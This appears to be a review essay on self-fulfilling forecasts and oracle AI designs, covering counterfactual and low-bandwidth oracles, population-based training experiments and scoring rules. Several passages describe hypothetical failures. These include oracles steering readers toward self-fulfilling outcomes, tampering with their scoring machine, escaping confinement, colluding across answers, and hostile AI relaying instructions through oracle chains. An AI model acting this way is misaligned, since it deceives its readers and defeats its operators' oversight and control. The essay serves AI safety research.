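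The objection is stronger against sacrifices for later gain than against self-fulfilling forecasts in general. If a newspaper announces a 90% chance of a run at each of many banks, and runs follow at nine in ten of them, the algorithm has no local error to correct.

### Does the predictor have to recognise itself?

John_Maxwell's main argument concerned self-awareness. He expected a predictor to treat data about itself like any other data, and he called such a system a dualist because it draws no connection between itself and the machine the data describe. He also argued that a predictor cannot take its own forecast into account before it has finished computing it. He contrasted this with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company is overvalued, realises that investors would react by selling, and looks instead for a column that would still be true after publication. He thought a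 predictor would not make this check unless somebody had built it in.

Evan Hubinger disagreed, arguing that machine learning favours simple models. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor, the network has to represent the predictor's behaviour. The network already contains the machinery that produces its predictions, so reusing it would be simpler than storing a second copy. A network that did this would in effect identify itself with the predictor in its data. John_Maxwell replied that a network can reuse a mechanism without recognising it as itself, just as a person can assume that two staplers work alike without thinking they are the same stapler. Hubinger and Maxwell did not reach agreement. Demski added that a predictor might have a good idea of its own output before finishing it, if its past behaviour was regular enough.

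Even if Hubinger is right, self-recognition gives the predictor information about its influence but no reason to exploit it. Like the expert in the bank example, the predictor would exaggerate only if it were also optimizing for the highest score.

John_Maxwell later came to think that a predictor could reach fixed points without recognising itself. John_Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes a predictor that has detected a machine whose forecasts always come true. The machine might be the predictor itself or a competitor's product. Suppose the predictor calculates a 50% chance of a bank run, then takes into account that the machine will announce this figure. The announcement would change the chance to 47.6%. Because the machine is always right, the predictor changes the announcement it expects to 47.6%, recalculates the outcome, and repeats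 these steps until the two agree. With the bank-run function, the steps give the same numbers as the first column of the table on refitting, but they all happen inside a single computation, before any forecast is published.

The same post describes a second mechanism. The predictor simulates itself, that simulation contains another, and so on until an inner copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy just outside it predicts what would happen after a crash. The next copy out predicts what would happen if people read that prediction, and each further layer applies the response function once more. If the innermost working copy arrived at 50%, twelve more layers would bring the outermost forecast to about 10%. Two predictors that have no information about themselves but receive each other's published forecasts could also move towards a fixed point together.

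None of these mechanisms is certain to produce self-fulfilling forecasts. When another user questioned the first one, John_Maxwell acknowledged that making the announcement match the outcome might make other parts of the predictor's account of the future fit less well, so a series of small corrections could stall. He still thought that a good search would tend to find a fixed point, because an account in which a reliable machine forecasts correctly is among the most plausible.

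He had offered a prize to the first commenter who could explain crisply how a dualist predictor might go wrong, and gave it to a user called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, a predictor has somehow come to believe that the box on its owner's desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The predictor does not know that it is the box. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully the owner protects the records, which depends on the box's forecast. The predictor therefore works out which answers would be self-fulfilling and picks the lowest, because an owner who expects to lose digital records will keep more on paper and need more paperclips. It reports this figure as its honest forecast, the owner neglects the records, and the forecast comes true.

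In this story the predictor does not value paperclips. A mistaken belief about a machine makes the machine behave as the belief describes, much as the rumour ruined Merton's bank. Training for accuracy alone would not correct the belief, because every forecast based on it turns out right. The example requires the predictor to have acquired this odd belief somehow, and Bunthut did not suggest a likely source for it.

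### When training selects among learners

The economist's comparison suggests another way this could happen. A trader in a prediction market profits from being right when others are wrong, so they could profit by causing events that nobody else expected. A learning system that keeps many candidate models and relies most on those with the best records resembles such a market. Kosoy suggested that one of these candidates might describe an agent with its own aims, which forecasts accurately until the system relies on it and then issues a forecast designed to change the world. Demski said he did not particularly trust his own reasoning about the market comparison. Both ideas are speculative, but competition among learners is an established training technique, and researchers can test its effects.

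Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how such competition can change a learner's behaviour when its task and performance measure stay the same. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own outputs. The incentive to cause one exists whenever doing so would improve performance. They call the incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to cause the shift more often than chance, no matter how much capacity and training it had. They designed two very simple tasks so that a learner with access to the incentive could be expected to pursue it.

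In the first task, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, it adds at least 0.25 to the current expected error, but the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make such predictions, as the objection from local errors would suggest.

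They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often did sacrifice accuracy on the second number to make the first one easier. Gradient descent still updated each learner towards zero, but selection kept the learners whose earlier bad predictions had made their current task easy.

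The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next move's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should defect, and a basic reinforcement learning algorithm did. With population-based training, many learners cooperated with their future selves, most often when the population was large and selection was frequent.

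Selection over several steps can favour investment in later rewards. But cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was due to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to have a higher reward when learners are compared. To test the two explanations separately, they ran an algorithm that could favour cooperation only by optimising over several steps, and it produced cooperation only when the optimisation period was longer than one step.

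They tested the correlation with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and did not select among learners. Although the algorithm was set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It estimated the value of defecting largely from periods when it had also defected on the previous move, and the value of cooperating largely from periods when it had previously cooperated. Pooling these periods made the two actions look about equally good. So a statistical error can make an algorithm act as if it were pursuing future rewards, even when its designers have set it to ignore them.

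Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. This brought undesirable behaviour close to the level without population-based training, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

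Their third experiment simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article each user will click. Showing an article increases that user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Across 20 paired trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders at the same accuracy, those trained this way had caused less change below about 60% accuracy and more above it. Context swapping did not work well here. The researchers built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the result concerns how training methods respond to it, not how strongly real readers react to recommendations.

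In the two simple tasks, an action improves the learner's score on a later step, whereas in the bank example a forecast improves its own score. A forecaster that optimized only its present score would pass both tests and could still forecast a 100% chance of a bank run. Context swapping would not prevent this either, since the forecaster is rewarded before the swap.

### Four simulated oracles

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, compared four ways of training an oracle in a 2019 simulation. On each turn the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5 and tries to minimise the squared difference between x and the outcome. The outcome is random, and both its average and its spread depend on x. Announcements of −2 and 4 are fixed points, since each equals the average outcome that follows it. The expected squared difference is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4, where the outcome varies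 much more.

The lowest loss from an ordinary forecast is 0.25, at −2.5, where the outcome is always −3. Armstrong also placed a rigged answer in a tiny region around 2.5, where the loss is zero. The rigged answer represents an output that gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking the people who run it.

The first oracle did not take its own influence into account. It started with a random number and then announced the average of all the outcomes it had seen, for 10,000 turns. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it converged to 4, the fixed point with the highest loss. In the other 30.7% it got stuck at −5 with a loss of 9, because each announcement below −2 led to an even lower outcome until the announcements reached the edge of the permitted range. The starting number explains nearly all of this split, since 30% of the possible starting numbers lie below −2. The oracle's loss was lower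 in its early turns than after it had finished learning.

The second oracle could announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 turns trying them all and then stuck with the one that had the lowest average loss. In 1,000 runs it chose −2 in 50.3% and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1, so chance decided between them. The forecast −3 is not a fixed point, because the outcome that follows it is always −4. Choosing by average loss therefore does not favor an honest forecast over a slightly false one when both have the same expected loss.

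When Armstrong gave the oracle 101 options, spaced a tenth apart, it used the same method to find the rigged answer at 2.5 and announced only that answer after the trial period. The loss fell from 1 to 0. With fewer options, the second oracle had avoided the rigged answer only because 2.5 was not among them.

The fourth oracle used the first one's averaging method with different data. Each turn had a 10% chance of an erasure, in which case 0 was published instead of the oracle's answer. The oracle learned only from those turns. When 0 is published, the average outcome is 1, and the oracle's answer quickly converged to 1. The rigged answer works only if somebody receives it, so it gave the oracle no advantage on the turns it learned from.

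On the other 90% of turns, people did receive the oracle's answer of 1, and the average outcome was then 2.

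## The counterfactual oracle and where it fails

Armstrong's fourth simulated oracle learned only from turns when nobody received its answer. It was a small version of a design that he and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wanted an oracle that would gain nothing by manipulating its readers, even if it were much cleverer than they were, but would still have a reason to answer well. They called it the counterfactual oracle because it chooses its answer as if nobody would read it.

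### How the design works

Suppose an investor wants to know how much profit a company will make next year. She asks the oracle, which writes its answer to a store that nobody can open yet. A random device then erases perhaps one answer in ten, and the oracle cannot predict which.

If there is no erasure, the investor reads the answer. By then the oracle's episode, meaning the period that counts towards its reward, has already ended with a reward of zero. If there is an erasure, the investor learns only that she will not get an answer. A program keeps the hidden answer until the company reports its profit, compares the two numbers and gives the oracle its reward.

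Armstrong and O'Rorke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the profit the company goes on to make, and S is a score that rises as the two get closer. E stands for the erasure, and I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S is minus the squared error, the average reward for answering o is

P(E) × (−(o − m)² − v),

where m is the average profit after an erasure and v is its variance. Unlike the expert in the bank example, the oracle cannot raise its score by making the outcome more certain. Nobody reads an answer that earns a reward, so m and v stay the same whatever the answer is. It can only close the gap between o and m, and its best answer is m. Armstrong and O'Rorke write this as E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. The factor P(E) shrinks all rewards in the same proportion, so making erasures rarer does not change which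 answer is best.

The oracle has to answer before the random draw, so nine times in ten the investor reads m, a forecast of what would have happened if she had received no forecast.

The design removes the reward for steering readers, but readers still react to the forecast. Suppose the newspaper in the bank example installs a counterfactual oracle, and the chance of a run in a month without a forecast is 20%. The oracle announces 20%, and by the response function the true chance becomes 15.8%. That is much better than the 94.6% that follows the best-scoring forecast. But if the chance without a forecast is 70%, the oracle announces 70% and the true chance becomes 71.8%. A forecast of 10% would also have come true and would have spared most of the banks, but the design doesn't reward the oracle for finding it.

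### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. Each company had a baseline profit, which it earned if nobody saw the oracle's forecast. If people saw the forecast, the company earned 0.7 times its baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast, so a higher forecast led to a higher profit.

For a company with a baseline of 6, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Once people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The fixed point, where p = 4.2 + 0.6p, is 10.5. A network refitted to published outcomes would move towards 10.5, going from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9 and 9.5.

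The counterfactual oracle stays at 6 because it is rewarded only on the hidden questions, where 6 is correct. Its published forecast is 1.8 too low every time, and a careful reader would soon start adding something to it. That would change how people react to a published 6, but the oracle would not adjust, because their reactions never enter its training data.

The experiment confirms that a learner trained this way finds the baseline and ignores a strong effect of publication. The network was too small to do anything more complex, such as tampering with its own score, so the result is evidence about the incentive but little evidence of how secure the arrangement would be with a more capable system.

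### The same design without a reward

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward, or whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. Armstrong (2019) says in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that such a system would be enough. The predictor receives a record of everything it has observed and forecast, with a special symbol, e, after each erasure. To answer a new question, the predictor works out what it would expect to observe next if e were the next item in the record.

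This works only if nothing about the forecast leaks out during an erasure. In Armstrong's formulation, once e is in the record, each possible observation must have the same probability whatever the forecast was.

He argued that these forecasts are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary predictor. If people read an ordinary predictor's output, its forecast has to be a fixed point, one that stays accurate after people react to it, and someone who does not know the world in detail cannot tell in advance where that point will lie. The counterfactual version avoids this problem because it predicts only what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

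Armstrong also suggested estimating the influence of publication by running the predictor with and without e and comparing the results. For the company with a baseline of 6, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5. The comparison can miss some influence when there are several fixed points. If a bank has a 10% chance of a run without a forecast, an ordinary predictor might also predict 10%. The difference would then be zero, even though a forecast of 90% would also have come true.

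The method extends to systems that take actions. Designers list the routes by which the system must not influence the outcome, such as people reading a forecast or pressing an off switch. They then score each action as if events on those routes had happened as they would have under some default action. An oracle is the case in which the only forbidden route is people reading the forecast.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restates the design in standard machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with correct answers, called labels. In online learning, it keeps learning while people use it. An erasure is the random selection of the current question as a training example. The oracle's output must not influence the label, though the people who produce the label may see the question.

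Christiano had described the same arrangement, under the name "counterfactual oversight", as a way of training systems to imitate human judgement. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he stressed that the training examples are chosen after the system has acted. Ordinary training data can go out of date or contain coincidental patterns that don't hold in later use. If any live question may become a training example, and the system can't tell which ones will, then it can't detect any difference between training and use.

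That also separates the design from training on historical records. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such training leaves open whether the system will later predict the world with its forecast in it or without it. Training on erased questions does better, because people would have read the answer if the random draw had gone the other way.

The guarantee depends on the draw being random across all questions, but operators will be tempted to exempt the urgent ones. If a newspaper never erases a forecast during a banking crisis, its oracle never trains on a crisis, and its training doesn't determine what it will do in one.

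### Nine questions in ten teach nothing

With a 10% erasure rate, the oracle learns from one question in ten. Suppose it has to estimate the probability of a recurring event that happens about half the time. For a standard error of five percentage points, it needs about 100 outcomes, and therefore 1,000 questions. If the operators erase only 1% of answers, it needs 10,000 questions. If the questions are about next year, the oracle also has to wait a year to learn from each one. Rubi and Johannes list this inefficiency as a drawback of the design, along with the loss of what the oracle could have learned from the other questions.

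The operators can raise the erasure rate, but then they get fewer answers. A better remedy is to train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only to correct it as conditions change. The corrections may still come late, and Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques could perform very badly while it adjusts.

A smaller problem is that the oracle receives zero reward for answers that people read. On average, this doesn't favour any answer over another, but it fills the oracle's training history with zeros that contain no information about accuracy. In a finite amount of training, these zeros add noise and could obscure the few informative rewards. Skipping the training update when people read the answer avoids this.

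These drawbacks apply to any learner, and they are why the design suits short-range questions that come up often. An organisation that runs forecasting bots could already withhold some of their forecasts at random, but it would have to do without those forecasts.

### Answers about a world without the answer

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this premise is false once the person who asked the question has seen the reply. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, he writes, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". He prefers to ask what will happen after someone has read the answer, and he proposes an oracle that reports a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

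Armstrong had conceded the point in 2019, writing in *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* that the oracle's answer might mean nothing to its readers because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A comet will return at the same time whether or not anyone reads the forecast. City officials who ask how many people a flood will kill want to know what will happen if they do nothing. If the oracle predicts 500 deaths and they evacuate everyone, the forecast turns out false, but it still gave them the information they needed. A driver choosing between two roads, however, needs to know where the traffic will be after other drivers have seen the forecast, and a counterfactual oracle cannot predict that. The objection is strongest in cases like hers, where many people read the same forecast and each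 has to anticipate the others.

Even the officials do not get quite what they asked for, because people may still act when an erasure prevents anyone from reading the answer. Officials who were worried enough to consult an oracle might evacuate the city when no answer comes. Few people would then die after an erasure, so the oracle would report a low number. Similarly, depositors who notice that the newspaper's monthly forecast is missing might take its absence as bad news. E(F | E) includes the effects of all such reactions.

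In reply, Armstrong proposed choosing questions whose answers are useful in both worlds, and he offered prizes for good ones. In his own example, a donor has a million possible AI safety projects to fund. The donor commits that, if there is an erasure, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and judge which did better. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. The answer describes a world in which the donor funded teams at random, but a team that does well there would probably also do well if the donor chose to fund it.

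Such questions are hard for the oracle, as the example shows. With a million teams, a random pair includes any given team only twice in a million draws. The program would almost never be able to check the oracle's choice directly, so the oracle would have to learn what makes a team succeed from comparisons between other teams.

Dai won the prize for the best counterfactual question. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best entries used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by having it predict what people would have achieved on their own. In one of Dai's entries, the oracle predicts the posts that would rank highest on a research forum over some future period. If the prediction is erased, people write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles them. If it isn't erased, the researchers get the ideas early. They will then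 never write those posts themselves, but this doesn't matter to them because it doesn't affect whether the arguments are good.

Another entry proposed asking the oracle for articles from future newspapers and journals, partly to get warning of disasters. It cautioned that a disaster bad enough to destroy the oracle or its scoring system would produce no reward, so the oracle would not be trained to predict one, and the absence of a warning could be falsely reassuring. An entry closer to existing practice proposed asking the oracle open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. After an erasure, the oracle's reward would be the points its forecasts would have earned on the site.

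An ordinary statistical model can produce a numerical forecast of a flood or a company's profit, but only a very capable system could predict next year's research. Dai also asked what would happen if the system could predict that research only approximately. An imperfect prediction of what a human would write might amount to a good prediction of what someone with slightly different values would write.

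### When readers get the forecast anyway

The argument for the design assumes that erasing an answer keeps the forecast from everyone. But the person who asked still wants to know and will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. Rubi and Johannes point out that, in training, the program then scores the hidden first answer against what actually happened after people read the second answer and acted on it.

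The company example can be used to work out how large the effect is. Let r be the chance that readers get an equivalent forecast even though the oracle's answer was erased. The average profit after an erasure is then

(1 − r) × 6 + r × (4.2 + 0.6p),

where p is the forecast that readers see. If the oracle gives the same forecast each time and learns to match this average, it settles at p = 6(1 − 0.3r)/(1 − 0.6r).

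| Chance that readers get the forecast anyway | Oracle's forecast | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Occasionally repeating a question does little harm, but if users ask again after every erasure, the oracle ends up at the fixed point, as it would without erasures.

For these companies that would not be a disaster, because there is only one fixed point and the forecast becomes more accurate. With the bank-run function, an oracle whose erased questions are always asked again could settle at 10% or 90%, depending on where it started. A training process that compares whole forecasting strategies by their scores would do even worse. Always announcing 100% would earn 0.892 on hidden answers, more than any honest strategy, because readers see the same announcement when the question is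 repeated and cause the run.

The obvious remedy is to forbid users from asking twice. Under the rules of Armstrong's contest, users run the oracle once per episode, ask it nothing else until the episode ends, and generally may not consult other oracles about the same problem. Such a rule is hard to apply to rephrased questions and even harder to apply to related ones. For example, a forecast of a company's dividend reveals much of what a forecast of its profit would.

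One could instead have the oracle assume that all its later answers will be erased too. Repeating a question then makes no difference, but the oracle needs training examples in which every repetition was erased. At a 10% erasure rate, four erasures in a row happen once in 10,000 attempts. The oracle would also be predicting the behaviour of a user who has asked four times and received nothing, and that user's situation is less like that of a user who gets an answer.

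A second oracle causes the same problem, even if every user follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and each ask it about the price of semiconductors. OpenAI's oracle predicts the price if nobody reads its answer, but people will still read the answer from DeepMind's oracle, so the prediction has to take that answer into account. DeepMind's oracle has to account for OpenAI's answer in the same way. If either forecast is not a fixed point, the other oracle's best answer differs from it, and both forecasts keep changing until they match at a fixed point.

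If each laboratory erases a tenth of its answers independently, and readers react the same way to one copy of a forecast as to two, the 90% row of the table applies. Both oracles forecast 9.5 for a company whose baseline is 6. With five laboratories, readers see at least one of the other four forecasts 99.99% of the time, so the erasures have almost no effect.

Each oracle's hidden answer still has no influence on the outcome, so neither gains by exaggerating to steer people, and together they arrive at a fixed point rather than the best-scoring forecast. This would change if an oracle treated its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles will choose, which Rubi and Johannes call acausal reasoning. Two identical oracles that reason this way might both announce that a bank run is certain, because each takes its own announcement as evidence that readers will see the same one from the other.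 Such reasoning requires far more of the systems than ordinary forecasting does.

The laboratories could share a random draw, so that they all erase their answers to the same question at the same time. This would restore the original guarantee, but competitors would have to agree on which questions match and give up their answers together. The shared draw would not cover forecasters outside the agreement.

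A more ambitious remedy would have each oracle predict a world without oracles. People in that world would still want forecasts, so they would probably build an oracle, and the prediction would have to include that oracle's answers. If the prediction instead assumes that oracles are impossible, it may be of little use in our world. Rubi and Johannes also see no way to train an oracle to make such predictions, since no random draw can produce a week in which oracles do not exist. A commenter on their post suggested the milder assumption that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. That world is closer to ours, but no random draw can produce it either.

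Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a simple one that always gives the same probabilities. The loop then ends after one step, because the simple oracle does not respond to anyone's forecast. In the company example, if the replacement always announced 5, the real oracle would answer 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. Armstrong's 2019 simulation worked much like this, since it published a 0 whenever it erased an answer. Operators of a single oracle can therefore train for this version by publishing the substitute's answer whenever they erase the oracle's. Several laboratories would all have to publish substitutes at once, so they would still have to coordinate.

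### What a very capable oracle might do

Apart from the acausal case, every failure described so far could happen with a small network that averages past outcomes. The remaining objections involve systems that can find flaws in their own scoring machinery, plan beyond the current question, or predict long texts in detail.

The design relies on a program to compare hidden answers with outcomes. Dai originally argued that if this program only measures the distance between two numbers, the oracle cannot gain by hacking it. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the comparison runs on a physical machine, which receives the oracle's output even during an erasure. A sufficiently capable oracle might find an output that makes the machine record an error of zero. The operators would not notice, because the design forbids them to look at the output. Dai replied that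 a memory store and a simple calculation should be much harder to exploit than a human reader, which seems right, but this only reduces the risk.

Christiano replied instead that gradient descent does not push a system towards tampering, since it leaves out this kind of influence just as it leaves out a forecast's effect on readers. If an oracle did set its recorded error to zero, gradient descent would stop adjusting it. He thought tampering would come from an oracle that had acquired an aim of its own during training. This is the problem of inner alignment, in which a trained system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded, while behaving well enough in training that nobody can tell.

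Dai then considered what goal the oracle would need. If its goal were a low recorded error, it would hack the program if it could. If its goal were an answer close to the outcome, it would leave the program alone, but it might break out of confinement and change the outcome to match its answer. A safe oracle must try to match the outcome while treating it as something it can't affect, even when it could. All three oracles earn the same rewards in training as long as tampering is impossible there. Dai thought the safe one "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce, and he added a note to his original post that he had changed his mind.

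The oracle must also optimize only for its score on the current question. If it optimizes for later scores too, erasure doesn't help, because it can use the answers that people do read to influence later questions. Rubi and Johannes note that such a counterfactual oracle would distort its forecasts to get easier questions in future, and would benefit the next time one of its answers was erased.

Whether training would produce this aim depends on the method. In the comments on Dai's post, the user Ofer described a procedure that scrambles all a network's settings after each failure and leaves them unchanged after each success. The networks that last are those that keep succeeding, including any that make their own later tasks easier. Ofer at first thought the argument applied to ordinary training, then withdrew it for gradient descent but kept it for evolutionary methods. Experiments by Krueger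 and colleagues with population-based training give the argument some support.

The commenters disagreed about gradient descent. Dai raised the objection from local errors and expected training to remove any concern for later questions. Hubinger was less confident, because a system that cares about the future in general might be simpler than one whose concern stops at the end of an episode, and training could find the simpler one first. If such a system never had a chance during training to trade present accuracy for later gain, its concern for the future would not show in its scores. Christiano said that most algorithms in common use are known to optimise, at least roughly, for reward within an episode. That is reassuring about what the algorithm rewards, but it doesn't settle Hubinger's worry about the goals of the resulting system.

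A strange objection came up in the comments on Armstrong's contest, and it applies even if the oracle has no bad intentions. In one entry, the user commits to a plan for the case where the oracle stays silent. They will watch events for a week, then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message. If all goes well, the user gets next week's disaster warnings and scientific papers today.

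But the oracle predicts whatever message would be written, no matter who writes it. Suppose a hostile AI system takes control during the week after an erasure and knows about the arrangement. It could write a message with instructions that would help it take control in the world where people read the oracle's answer. An accurate oracle would reproduce this text. The same commenter pointed out that messages could travel back over much longer periods. Next week's message might contain an oracle's prediction of the following week's message, and so on. A hostile system decades in the future could then send instructions to people today through a chain of oracles.

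Dai replied that the hostile system would have to accept a loss in its own world, where the answer was erased, for gains in a different one. Not every system would make that choice. The chain can also be broken without giving up much. If an answer from an oracle that looks N days ahead is erased, its users stop consulting oracles for N days. The world that the oracle predicts then contains no further oracle messages, so no message from beyond those N days can reach it. Most of the time there is no erasure, and users can ask as many questions as they like. A kind of insurance fund could compensate those who lose out when there is one. A hostile system that arises within the N days could still send a message back one step.

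Dai lists two variants in his post. In one, the oracle foresees that a hostile agent will gain control of its training data, so it gives answers that serve the agent. In the other, the oracle comes to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will change the labels at some point. Both depend on long chains of assumptions about what a very capable predictor would believe.

All of these dangers grow as the answer gets longer and covers a more distant future. A year's worth of research papers has plenty of room for a hidden message, unlike a company's profit for next quarter, which has almost none. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies on shortening the answer to limit what any author could put into it.

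## Other designs that remove the incentive or the choice

A low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a short list that its operators consider safe. People can read every answer it gives, unlike those of the counterfactual oracle. Researchers have since proposed other designs that let people read every forecast. Some ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, some make two predictors compete, and one reports a set of probabilities when several would prove accurate if reported. None of the papers behind these designs reports a test on a language model. The closest tests are experiments on joint scoring, which used small neural networks.

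### Answers from a short list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes a design in which the operators give the oracle a question, a list of permitted answers and a reward that depends on what happens afterwards. The oracle picks an answer, people read it and act on it, and the episode ends once the oracle gets its reward. If the question is which of 26 shares will do best next week, the reward could be 1 for naming the best performer, 0.96 for the runner-up and 0 for the worst.

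Operators might draw up the list by estimating the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and allowing only shorter ones. A bribe or a threat could fit in a paragraph, but hardly in a "yes" or "no". The oracle cannot give an answer that is not on the list, however clever it is, so the safety of the design depends on the operators' judgement of what belongs there.

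The reward also has to be episodic, because an oracle that cared about later rewards could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose operators trust any answer of up to five bits (32 possibilities) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward one half before asking for the other. If they can judge only the complete answer, the oracles might cooperate on a ten-bit message that nobody has vetted.

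Short answers, even a single bit, can still be self-fulfilling. Suppose the newspaper's oracle may say only "run" or "no run", and earns a point for being right. If readers treat these answers as forecasts of 100% and 0%, then under the bank-run function "run" is correct 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9%. The oracle therefore says "run", which is enough to ruin the bank.

Armstrong and O'Rorke recognised this problem and recommended questions that are "top answer preserving". For such a question, the answer that would score highest if the oracle stayed silent also scores highest when people read the oracle's answer. Readers may still influence the outcome, as long as they don't change which answer is best. For example, suppose the oracle must name the share that will gain the most next week, and that without its answer share A would gain 4% and share B 3%. If being named adds half a point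 to a share's gain, A gains the most whichever share the oracle names, so the question is top answer preserving. If being named adds two points, B would gain 5% once named and beat A, so the oracle would have no reason to prefer A. To tell whether a question qualifies, the operators need to know roughly how strongly readers respond.

### A forecast for each response

A forecaster can avoid predicting how people will respond by making a separate forecast for each response. Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij show why this can help in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In their simplified example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single forecast can then be correct. A forecast of 80% leads to distancing, so the true chance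 of many cases is zero, while a forecast of 30% leads to no distancing, so the true chance is 100%.

Now suppose the forecaster reports two probabilities, one of an epidemic if there is no distancing and one of an epidemic if there is. The correct pair is 100% and 0%. Officials read both numbers and choose distancing, and few people fall ill. Both numbers are still correct, because neither depends on what the officials decide. The officials also learn what will happen under the policy they choose, which a counterfactual oracle would not tell them.

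Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecaster knows only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is not guaranteed to exist unless the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed responses. For instance, if the forecast frightens residents into staying at home before the officials act, the list has to include their behaviour too. A hidden cause of both the response and the outcome can also break the guarantee. For example, hospitals might privately warn the officials of a surge, making distancing more common in the worst outbreaks.

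*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, gives a more everyday example of an incomplete list. Someone choosing lunch asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant, but not for each dish. The predictor could push the diner towards a cheap dish, which might be easier to predict, by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal. Adding dishes to the list prevents this, but the list grows quickly.

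Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because people choose only one response and nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the others were right. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in this setting, even when the outcome of each response doesn't depend on the forecast.

One of their remedies is to score the forecaster with an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between its forecast and the probability the forecast brings about. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast p for two similar banks and records each outcome, y₁ and y₂, as 1 for a run and 0 for no run. If the outcomes are independent, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − f(p))². Used as a penalty, this product measures only error, without the extra penalty for uncertainty that rewarded exaggeration. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%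 then have an average penalty of zero, and a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of about 0.003. The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, but it still has three equally good forecasts to choose from. Real bank runs also tend to spread from one bank to another, so their outcomes would not be independent.

### Two predictors with opposed scores

A hospital example in *Joint Scoring Rules* shows the danger of unchecked forecasts. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast of the risk of death and gives extra care only when the forecast exceeds 70%, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. These patients get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

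Asking for conditional forecasts does not solve the problem if there is only one predictor. If the predictor honestly forecasts a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it, the hospital provides the care, and the predictor's quadratic score averages 0.68. If it instead reports 90% without care and 95% with it, the hospital decides that the care is useless and doesn't provide it, so the false forecast is never tested. The predictor's score then averages 0.82, because death without care is more predictable than survival with it.

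Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this is a general problem. They proved that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, it cannot both keep a single predictor honest and let the decision maker always take the best action.

 

Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each its own score minus the other's. The table applies this to the hospital example. For each option, the hospital uses the more optimistic forecast, then it picks the option with fewer expected deaths. Each pair of forecasts lists the chance of death without care, then with care.

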